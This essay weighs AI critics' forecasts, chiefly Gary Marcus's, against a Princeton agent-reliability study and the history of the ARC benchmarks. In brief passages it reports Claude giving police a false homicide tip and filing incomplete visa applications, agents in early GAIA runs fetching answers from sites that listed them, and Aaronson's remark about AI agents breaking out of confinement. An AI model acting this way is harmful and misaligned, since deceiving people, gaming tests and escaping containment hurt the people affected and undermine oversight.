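Let *s* be the share of an agent's five attempts at a task that succeed. The variation among the attempts is s(1 − s). It is zero if all five end the same way, and it would reach its maximum of 1/4 if half of them succeeded. The consistency score for the task is

consistency = 1 − s(1 − s) / (1/4) = (2s − 1)^2

Four successes in five give (2 × 0.8 − 1)^2 = 0.36.

| Successes in five attempts | Consistency score |
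|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 |

A task that the agent always fails scores 1, the same as a task it always completes. Rabanser and colleagues intended this. A company can have people do the tasks that an agent always fails, but it can't plan around random failures.

The drawback is that a high score does not mean that the agent works. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one agent has an accuracy of 12.9 percent and another 79.2 percent, and both score 0.84 for consistency. With five attempts per task, these two averages are enough to estimate how often two attempts at the same task would both succeed:

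pass^2 ≈ accuracy − (5/16) × (1 − consistency)

On the measure of reliability that matters to most users, the weaker agent scores about 8 percent and the stronger one 74 percent.

The consistency score is more useful for showing how an agent fails. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on every task would have an average consistency score of about 0.49 over five attempts. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages the results of both benchmarks, and its most accurate agent had an accuracy of 80.0 percent and a consistency score of 0.85. Most of that agent's failures must therefore have been on tasks that it failed nearly every time, which fits a ceiling objection better than a tail objection.

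### What improved and what did not

The table below compares the five least accurate agents in the tracker with the five most accurate. The last column gives the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.75 would be 50 percent.

| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.33 | 0.77 | 66% |
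| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Same result each time | 0.71 | 0.81 | 35% |
| Same order of steps each time | 0.69 | 0.71 | 6% |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.85 | 0.89 | 27% |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 | 18% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 | 69% |
| Tasks with no broken rule | 0.85 | 0.97 | 79% |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The raw scores exaggerate the difference, because accuracy started much lower and had more room to rise. In the table's last column, reliability still lags, but by less. The table also sorts agents by accuracy rather than age, though accuracy did rise steadily with newer models.

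Even good agents lost accuracy when questions were reworded. The agent with the best overall reliability on GAIA answered 68.5 percent of the original questions correctly but only about 53 percent after rewording, keeping 77 percent of its accuracy. Discrimination was also poor. The most accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.54 on this measure, so its confidence was almost useless for deciding which of its answers to check.

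Calibration and compliance with rules improved at least as much as accuracy did. A good average can hide overconfidence and broken rules, and a critic who expected all such failures to persist would have been wrong about these two. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained their models for calibration and compliance, but the companies publish too little about their training to confirm this. On τ-bench, however, nearly all the agents were still badly overconfident, and even the newest sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount.

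Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways and so varies more between attempts. Consistency also depended on the type of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the model a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench, where it had a fixed set of tools, but only 0.61 on GAIA, where it could search the web. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable overall than its predecessor.

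### Weak points of the study

The first version of the study, from February 2026, had a mistake in its consistency formula, which gave a task a score of zero unless all five attempts had the same result. Four successes in five therefore scored 0 instead of 0.36, and the old overall score was the share of tasks with five identical results. On Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page, for example, the model's old τ-bench score of 0.423 corresponds to 11 of 26 tasks.

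Four readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it. They say the general trend still holds, but the correction weakens one of their claims. The final paper calls consistency of results low across all models. But the corrected scores suggest progress, at least among the best models. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, while the other eleven score between 0.55 and 0.80.

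The overall score also depends on how the researchers weighted its parts. According to Princeton University's *Methodology* page, consistency of results makes up a third of the consistency dimension, which makes up a third of the overall score. Whether an agent gets the same result every time therefore counts for only one ninth of the overall score. Whether it takes similar steps counts for just as much, and on that measure strong agents are hardly better than weak ones. Many users would not care whether an agent checks the stock before or after the price. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied methods can be useful and that other weights would be reasonable. They also point out that they chose their measures before running the experiments, so they could not have picked the ones that made progress look slow.

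The test of tool failures was probably too easy. The software was supposed to make 20 percent of tool calls fail, but in the published outline of the code, it retries each failed call itself up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of recovery. All three retries fail only about one time in ten, so the agent would see a failure in roughly one call in 50. This may explain why most agents scored close to 1.

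A narrow set of tasks also limits the study. It uses only 26 tasks from τ-bench, so a single task changes an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points. GAIA's answers are on the internet, and in early runs some agents went straight to sites that listed them. The researchers blocked the common sites for the final version.

For each benchmark, the study used only one agent setup, the software that gives a model its tools and passes on the results. A different setup can change scores a great deal. According to Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of scientific programming, with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the HAL team's own setup. With Claude Code, it scored 77.8 percent, or 95.5 percent after people corrected grading errors, and the team declared the benchmark solved. Those scores measure accuracy, and nobody knows whether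 a better setup would also make agents more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test this with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Finally, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged whether much newer models had broken the rules. It could have missed subtle violations, so the improvement in compliance is less certain than the improvement in calibration, which can be measured with only an answer key. However, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which the researchers sent to a US standards agency, explains that an agent that answers correctly and confidently looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers left out the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

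### Could enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that raising accuracy is enough to make an agent consistent only if accuracy reaches or comes very close to 100 percent. Below that, two equally accurate agents can fail in different ways. On the tracker, for example, two agents with accuracies of about 50 percent scored 0.55 and 0.67 for consistency of results. The effect on repeated success is modest, since by the formula for two attempts, the first would succeed twice in a row on about 36 percent of tasks and the second on about 40 percent.

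Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, an essay about the study, that agents working alone when the stakes are high should be between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accurate. They do not think that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. An assistant whose work a person reviews can be much less reliable and still be useful.

They admit that they could be wrong, since agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think that going from 99 to 99.9 percent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. They can't test this assumption with their data, because no agent in the study was much more than 80 percent accurate. Going from 80 to 99.9 percent would mean cutting the error rate by a factor of 200.

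### Routine business tasks

Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* also used five runs per task, testing 18 models on routine business work. It reports that GPT-5.5 did best, completing 52 percent of the tasks in all five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 36 percent, and most of the weaker models were in the teens or single digits. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding problems.

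GPT-5.5 reached only about 60 percent even on Toloka's most generous scoring. If that scoring counts every task with at least one success in five attempts, GPT-5.5 failed about 40 percent of the tasks every time and had mixed results on only about 8 percent. Most of its failures would then be on tasks it could not do at all, as they were for the most accurate agent in the Princeton study, and running it again would rarely have helped.

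When an agent fails the same 40 percent of tasks every time, the problem is closer to the performance ceiling that skeptics predicted than to rare failures. Such results count against the other half of the hypothesis, at least for now. The ceiling may not last long, since accuracy on both Princeton benchmarks rose steadily with newer models.

Both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they cannot show whether the newest models repeat their successes more often. Princeton University had not yet tested even Claude Opus 4.8 when it published its final results.

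## One critic's forecasts scored as a complete list

Judging critics by well-known cases such as driverless cars and the Riemann hypothesis is risky, because the choice of cases can create a pattern by itself. Suppose critics made ten ceiling objections and ten tail objections, and five of each kind turned out wrong. The two kinds would have identical records, but someone who described only four of the failed ceiling objections and three of the surviving tail objections would have seven cases that all fit the hypothesis that ceiling objections fail and tail objections survive.

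A complete list of one critic's forecasts is a better test, because the critic chose the items before anyone knew the outcomes. Gary Marcus is a good subject because he has published lists since 2018, many of them with deadlines, that contain both kinds of objection. His record can show whether the two kinds fared differently when the same person made them, but not how critics in general have done. The items also aren't all independent, since a single advance can decide several at once.

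### Six lists

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) raised ten concerns, such as deep learning's need for huge amounts of data and its trouble with cause and effect. He traced many of them to a problem he had found in 1997, when he trained small networks to reproduce binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks got some new even numbers right but failed on every odd one, giving 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 as the last digit.

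Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". They describe the systems of 2018 and do not forecast anything, so later successes do not make them wrong.

In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not do in 2029: explain accurately what happens in a movie, reliably answer questions about a novel, cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen, reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and formalize arbitrary proofs. According to The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022), Musk would win if AI did at least three, and other experts helped raise the stake from $100,000 to $500,000. Musk did not take the bet.

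That December, before GPT-4 came out, Marcus made seven predictions about it in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He later reissued almost the whole essay as *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, replacing "GPT-4" with "GPT-5", so counting both lists would count the same claims twice.

In March 2024 he made seven predictions for that year:

- seven to ten models as good as GPT-4
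- no massive advance, meaning no GPT-5 or a disappointing one
- price wars
- very little "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors, for any company
- no robust solution to hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements
- modest lasting adoption by businesses
- modest profits, split among seven to ten companies

At the turn of 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions for the coming year. Eleven were about what the technology could do, and most of the others were about matters such as regulation, lawsuits and jobs. The last list is the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

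Those 11 predictions and the other five lists contain 50 items in total. Predictions about hallucinations appear three times, and four of the five items for 2029 are also in the Brundage bet. Counting each claim once leaves 39. This total excludes forecasts Marcus made separately, such as the one about image failures in 2027.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus and Brundage left out physical work, so the cooking task is missing. The six tasks that were not on the 2029 list are:

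- writing biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations
- learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solving original puzzles in it
- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
- writing Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human involvement
- writing Oscar-caliber screenplays on the same terms
- making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries on the same terms

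Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The loser gives money to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does.

At these ten-to-one odds, the bet favored Brundage only if his chance of winning was above 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent. If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, that would require about an 89 percent chance on each. Marcus needed only to believe that Brundage's chance was below 91 percent. A win for Marcus would therefore be evidence that Brundage was overconfident, but readers could learn little from it about Marcus's own forecast. In a note, the two men warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

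Brundage loses if AI fails any three of the ten tasks. This threshold gives great weight to the three most ambitious creative and scientific tasks, which cover books, screenplays and discoveries, because failing those would make him lose even if AI did the other seven perfectly.

Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on September 2, 2026, that the number of solved tasks was "approximately zero". That is probably too low. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, had already judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. AI has also made great progress on formalizing proofs.

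The video game task looks close too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In this benchmark, an agent explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and has to work out the goal. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. "Almost any new video game" is a broader requirement, but these results are good evidence that Astra can learn an unfamiliar environment quickly.

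The coding task is harder to judge. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would complete half of the software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check, need few new ideas, and take people years or even decades. At 90 percent reliability, it expected AI to complete only tasks that take people hours or days. The bet, however, requires reliably bug-free code, and a user who is not an expert may be unable to check it.

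The discovery task may depend on how much human help the judges allow. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that AI could not have found it without months of guidance from Alpöge. Other results needed less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. AGI Society describes a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI reported that an unreleased model generated the proof and that Astra then formalized and verified it, but the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny in September. The judges would also have to decide whether mathematics counts, since it has no Nobel Prize.

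### Marcus's own scores and the inversion test

Marcus judged that all seven of his predictions for 2024 were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception because of OpenAI's o3 model, which had been announced but not released. In a review of 2025, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. That count excludes six medium-confidence and two low-confidence predictions.

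He has also admitted mistakes. He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, and after it did so at a valuation of more than $150 billion, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He conceded that his forecast of widespread disillusionment with AI in 2024 was overstated, and that misinformation from AI had done less harm than he feared.

Marcus asked a critic to assess the 2024 list, and the critic scored it at 3.25 out of seven. The critic wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted the year better. This is useful for vague predictions because the scorer has to consider what would have counted as a miss. The opposite of modest business adoption, for example, is adoption that is either almost absent or unusually fast. The critic thought adoption had been unusually fast and gave Marcus no credit for that prediction.

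The predictions about price wars and hallucinations earned full credit, and the one about moats earned 0.8. The critic counted more than 20 GPT-4-level models and gave the prediction about their number 0.35. The prediction of modest profits got 0.1, and "no massive advance" got zero because models that reason before answering had appeared that year.

The result of an inversion test depends on which opposite is chosen and what the original words mean. Marcus replied that many companies had tried AI without adopting it, and that he had named GPT-5 as the standard for a massive advance. GPT-5 had not appeared. He deserves credit for that forecast, because in January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76 percent chance that GPT-5 would come out before 2025.

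The inversion test also ignores how surprising a correct prediction was. One way to measure this uses *q*, the probability that other people gave to what actually happened:

credit = log₂(1 / q)

The prediction that GPT-5 would not arrive in 2024 had a *q* of 0.24, which gives a credit of 2.06. If other people had given a 98 percent chance that hallucinations would continue, predicting it would earn 0.03, about one-seventieth as much. Nine of the 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, modest profits or hallucinations. Most things do continue from year to year, so getting 16 of the 17 right is less impressive than it sounds.

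Marcus was generous in places when he scored his own predictions. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental*, he reviewed 21 claims from a 2022 article and marked none of them wrong. Some were hardly forecasts, such as the remark that few fields had seen more hype. In March 2024 he wrote that there was "still no commercial rollout" of driverless cars, although Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020.

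Optimists did worse over short periods. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it collected about 2025 overestimated AI, but warned that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable short-term predictions. Short deadlines also help skeptics. One optimist in the collection gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI o-series model would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025. None did, but one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved less than 11 months after the deadline.

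### The complete count

In the tables below, *held* means a claim is still true or was true at its own deadline. *Overtaken* means later events contradict it. *Disputed* means informed people could reasonably score it either way, and *open* means its deadline has not passed. Each task in the Brundage bet counts as a prediction that AI will not do it, although Marcus bet only on the total.

The first table lists the 12 ceiling objections.

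| Claim | Source of the claim | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | 2018 | Disputed | Li and Sproat's test used a few dozen examples, but the original training needs vast amounts of data |
| Has no natural way to handle nested structure | 2018 | Overtaken | Li and Sproat |
| Cannot make open-ended inferences with anything like human accuracy | 2018 | Overtaken | Rabanser and colleagues' tests of web research |
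| Does not make good use of existing knowledge | 2018 | Overtaken | Torres, on the number theory behind the Riemann proof |
| Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | 2018 | Disputed | AGI Society, on unfamiliar environments |
| GPT-4 will not be AGI (artificial general intelligence), and none will arrive in 2025 | GPT-4 list, 2025 | Held | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Scaling alone will not produce trustworthy general AI | GPT-4 list | Disputed | Recent successes also used reasoning, tools and checkers |
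| No leap to a GPT-5-level model | 2024, 2025 | Disputed | Marcus called GPT-5 underwhelming; his critic pointed to reasoning models |
| No humanoid robot close to a capable housekeeper in 2025 | 2025 | Held | Marcus, quoting Brooks |
| No Pulitzer-caliber books | Bet | Open | Marcus |
| No Oscar-caliber screenplays | Bet | Open | Marcus |
| No Nobel-caliber discoveries without much human help | Bet | Open, may soon fail | Torres, on results from a single prompt |

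Marcus made slightly more tail objections. One was that developers would fail to make GPT-4 follow human values reliably. Newer models still have this problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an Anthropic report in which Claude gave Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website.

| Claim | Source of the claim | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
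|---|---|---|---|
| Works poorly when the world changes | 2018 | Held | NHTSA, on Waymo and closed lanes |
| Is easily fooled and makes unpredictable errors | 2018, GPT-4 list, 2025 | Held | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Is hard to engineer with, because guarantees are lacking | 2018 | Held | Rivers, on repeated Waymo recalls |
| Reasons unreliably | GPT-4 list, 2025 | Held | Apple's tests with word problems and puzzles |
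| Hallucinates | GPT-4 list, 2024, 2025 | Held | Marcus; his critic agreed about 2024 |
| Cannot reliably supply output to other programs | GPT-4 list | Disputed | Yao and colleagues' agents used tools, but inconsistently |
| Does not reliably follow human values | GPT-4 list | Held | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Agents will be far from reliable in 2025 | 2025 | Held | Rabanser and colleagues |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora will have trouble with physics | 2025 | Disputed | No agreed limit on errors |
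| Cannot reliably answer questions about novels | 2029, bet | Open, disputed | *2025 in AI predictions* and Marcus disagree |
| Cannot reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 2029, bet | Open | Redwood Research |
| Cannot formalize arbitrary proofs | 2029, bet | Open, will probably fail | Hales |
| Cannot write obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Bet | Open | Marcus |
| Cannot write legal briefs without inventing cases | Bet | Open | Marcus |

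The remaining 13 items are mixed or belong to neither kind. One of them concerns neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules, search or formal logic.

| Claim | Source of the claim | Kind | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns shallow patterns that transfer poorly | 2018 | Mixed | Disputed | AGI Society, against Apple's tests with irrelevant remarks |
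| Cannot follow a movie accurately | 2029, bet | Mixed | Open | Marcus |
| Cannot learn almost any new video game | Bet | Mixed | Open, may soon fail | AGI Society |
| Cannot cook in an arbitrary kitchen | 2029 | Mixed | Open | Marcus, quoting Brooks on robots |
| No system will solve more than four Brundage tasks in 2025 | 2025 | Mixed | Held | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Driverless cars will stay in a modest number of cities in 2025 | 2025 | Mixed | Held | Brooks |
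| Is not transparent | 2018 | Neither | Held | Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* |
| Seven to ten GPT-4-level models | 2024 | Neither | Overtaken | Marcus's critic counted more than 20 |
| Price wars | 2024 | Neither | Held | Marcus and his critic agreed |
| Very little moat | 2024 | Neither | Disputed | His critic gave 0.8 |
| Modest lasting business adoption | 2024 | Neither | Disputed | His critic gave 0 |
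| Modest profits | 2024 | Neither | Disputed | His critic gave 0.1 |
| Neurosymbolic AI will become much more prominent | 2025 | Neither | Disputed | Marcus thought it was starting to rise |

These are the totals:

| Kind | Items | Held | Overtaken | Disputed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 12 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Tail | 14 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Mixed | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
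| All | 39 | 13 | 4 | 11 | 11 |

The totals lean toward the hypothesis, but the size of the difference depends on how the disputed items are scored. Excluding the open items, the list has nine ceiling objections and nine tail objections. If every disputed item is scored as the hypothesis predicts, two of the ceiling objections and all nine tail objections held. If every disputed item is scored the other way, six ceiling objections and seven tail objections held.

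The three objections about performance ceilings that later progress has overtaken also all come from the 2018 paper, which described the systems of its time. None of the ceiling forecasts that Marcus dated has clearly failed. The two that held were about GPT-4 and the year 2025, so they are weak evidence of permanent limits.

Most of the seven tail objections that held don't specify a failure rate, so a model could become a hundred times more reliable and still hallucinate often enough to make the prediction true.

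People dispute the claim that scaling alone will not be enough partly because they disagree about what counts as another technique. While working on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote compact symbolic notes about the state of each environment. Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. A supporter of scaling could reply that nobody had to build a separate symbolic system if a language model learned to write such notes by itself. Marcus acknowledged that little is known about how Astra works.

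### How one word changes the kind of claim

Removing a word or two would turn many of the tail objections into ceiling objections. One success would refute "AI will not write 10,000 lines of code", but refuting "AI will not *reliably* write 10,000 lines of *bug-free* code" would take a long record. All five forecasts for 2029 contain such a word ("accurately" once, "reliably" twice and "arbitrary" twice). Seven of the ten Brundage tasks have similar qualifiers, such as "without hallucinating any cases". In the GPT-4 list, "reliable" and its variants appear nine times, in four of the seven predictions.

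Seven of the 14 tail objections are in the table because of this kind of wording. Without that wording, at least the forecast about proofs would already have failed, since AI has formalized Fermat's Last Theorem.

An older argument involved the same distinction. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander noted that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. In his GPT-4 forecast, Marcus expected the model to solve many of the specific items in earlier tests but still to get "tripped up", particularly in longer and more complex scenarios.

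How strict such a forecast is depends on the number of trials. Suppose a legal brief cites 30 cases and a model invents each citation with a probability of 1 in 100. The model would write one brief with no invented cases about 74 percent of the time, but ten in a row only about 5 percent of the time. In the Brundage bet, only the task on proofs states a number of trials (20), so whether this model passes the task on briefs could depend on how many the judges request.

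## How shifting standards and unequal burdens of proof distort the score

The number of trials also affects the score for critics as a group. Given enough attempts, a system will usually succeed at a task at least once, which refutes the claim that it never will, and fail at least once, which confirms the claim that it will still fail sometimes.

Suppose that people give a system 1,000 independent attempts at some kind of task, with the same chance of success each time.

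| Success on one attempt | At least one success in 1,000 | At least one failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | practically certain |
| 0.1% | 63% | practically certain |
| 1% | 99.996% | practically certain |
| 50% | practically certain | practically certain |
| 99% | practically certain | 99.996% |
| 99.9% | practically certain | 63% |
| 99.99% | practically certain | 10% |

If a system succeeds between 1 and 99 percent of the time, the ceiling objection is almost certain to fail and the tail objection is almost certain to survive. The system could improve from 1 to 99 percent, cutting its errors by a factor of 99, without changing either result. Part of the pattern in the hypothesis therefore reflects only that AI performance falls somewhere in this wide range.

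The burden of proof depends on what a critic predicts. A prediction that deep learning will never do something can be proved wrong but not right, because there is always more time. It may take only an afternoon to confirm a prediction that a system will still fail sometimes, and almost nothing could refute it.

### Making both claims equally risky

Stating a failure rate and a date in the prediction removes most of the imbalance. A critic could predict that at the end of 2027 the best public model will still make a serious error in at least 5 percent of legal briefs. Both sides would agree on what counts as serious, have the model write 200 new briefs, and give the critic the win if ten or more contain such an error. The critic would have a 0.4 percent chance of losing if the true error rate were 10 percent, and a 0.7 percent chance of winning if it were 2 percent.

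A critic can state a ceiling objection in the same form, for example by predicting that fewer than 5 percent of the briefs will be good enough to file. The critic can make the two claims equally risky by choosing limits that informed outsiders think are equally likely to hold.

Even careful forecasts can be open to dispute. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed ten forecasts its author had made in January. The author had given AI an 80 percent chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20 percent chance for each of five harder ones. If those odds were right, AI should manage about five of the ten. By mid-August it had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and probably a third, a simple story game. Planning a 100-guest wedding was still far off, which the author blamed on weak reliability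 and judgment.

The forecast about mathematics was harder to score. It concerned writing a paper good enough for a top journal. AI agents had proved more than a dozen open results by then, but several people doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write such a paper. The forecaster had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and considered the forecast "beaten in spirit".

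### Moving the goalposts or fixing the test

Goalpost shifting means changing what counts as success after a system has met or nearly met the original standard. Fixing a bad test can look like goalpost shifting, since people often notice a flaw only when a system exploits it.

There are some ways to tell an honest repair of a test from a shifted standard. A real flaw, such as a wrong answer key, exists whichever side it helps. For example, when the Princeton researchers left out the faulty airline tasks, the predictability scores of nearly all the agents went up. An honest repair also leaves the old result on the record. The critic concedes that the system passed the test and explains why the test now seems too easy, rather than claiming that it never mattered. The best evidence of good faith is announcing the change before the results come in.

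### The ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a good case because its makers have replaced it twice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, recounts its history. In 2019 François Chollet, who later cofounded the foundation, argued that researchers should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than by its skill at a particular task, which it can gain through enormous amounts of practice, as Go programs do.

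Each of Chollet's puzzles shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorized answers don't help. A person needs only basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry, to solve them.

The foundation argues from the results that language models that answer without reasoning first can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training, so making them larger will not enable them to solve unfamiliar puzzles. As of March 2026, it reported that the newest models of this kind still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles.

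The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of small programs. In 2024, a contest entry reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, in which a network adjusts its parameters while working on each new puzzle. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had included the public practice puzzles in o3's training.

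Willison (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. OpenAI gave no price for the other setting, but at the same rate for computing it would have been about $2,900 a puzzle. The extra computing roughly halved the error rate, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent. If errors followed the power law used above for driverless cars, *a* would be about 0.13, and cutting errors to a tenth would take about 55 million times as much computing. Two results are too few to establish such a law, but they suggest why developers also looked for better methods.

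ARC-AGI-2, launched in March 2025, kept the colored grids but required more steps of reasoning. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the original test. The best contest entry of 2025 solved 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams in the 2026 contest passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize, and that Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25 percent.

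ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A system gets full marks only if it finishes every level in about as few actions as people need on their first try. The best verified score was 0.51 percent at launch and 7.78 percent in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

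ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions, at a cost of about $26,000. With a "provider adapter" that let it keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9 percent for about $19,000. By December, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent without the adapter and 100 percent with it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2 percent.

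| Version | Launched | Passing standard | Passed by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 85% | o3, December 2024, over the cost limit | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 85% | Four contest teams, 2026 | At most 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Human efficiency | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, with the adapter | Five months |

### Which changes came in advance

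When o3's results came out, a successor to the original ARC-AGI puzzles was already on the way. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reports Chollet's view that o3 might score under 30 percent on the new puzzles, even with heavy computing, while a smart person would score over 95 percent without training. His case for replacing the old puzzles did not depend only on o3, since a combination of several contest entries had already scored 81 percent on them.

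ARC Prize had released a preview of the third version of its benchmark by August 2025, when nobody was close to solving the second. It defined success in the paper and said at launch that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence. So when it declined in September to call Astra a general intelligence, it was keeping to the terms it had set.

The foundation also predicted that AI would need many more actions than people even when it finished a game. With the adapter, Astra usually needed fewer, and the foundation reported that it had guessed wrong.

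Some changes to the test came after the results. The foundation suspects that recent models had trained on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. ARC uses numbers to stand for colors, and Google's Gemini 3 used the right color for each number although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the color code. The foundation concluded that hidden test items have to differ more from the public ones. Changing the test for this reason is a repair, because the flaw is real and anyone can check the evidence for it.

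The adapter was a late change in AI's favor. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official setup made models forget their earlier reasoning. The foundation now publishes scores without the adapter, to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and with it, to show how well each model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

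The foundation calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target", so no system can ever pass the series as a whole. Critics who cite each new version as proof that AI still falls short are relying on a test its makers design around whatever AI can't yet do. The time each version lasts is more informative, and it has dropped from five years to five months. These times aren't strictly comparable because the standards differ, but a decline that steep is hard to attribute to easier tests.

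ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. The foundation named this as a weakness of AI in its April paper, so the subject is no surprise. The test's fairness will depend on its passing standard, which nobody has published yet.

### Skeptics and optimists who changed the standard

Researchers have long complained of an "AI effect", in which people stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes an example. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, the common reaction was that a hundredfold increase in model size had brought disappointing gains. Two years later, people called the same gains obvious and dismissed them as mere engineering.

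The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the complaint more forcefully in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026). He recalls that 20 years earlier even his most skeptical colleagues would have named two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of confinement, and AI solving major mathematical problems. Both had now happened. He objects to a "neverending shell game" in which people say that nobody ever doubted the latest achievement and name another that would really change their minds. His test is to imagine how one would have reacted to the news 20 years earlier. He counts himself among those who were wrong.

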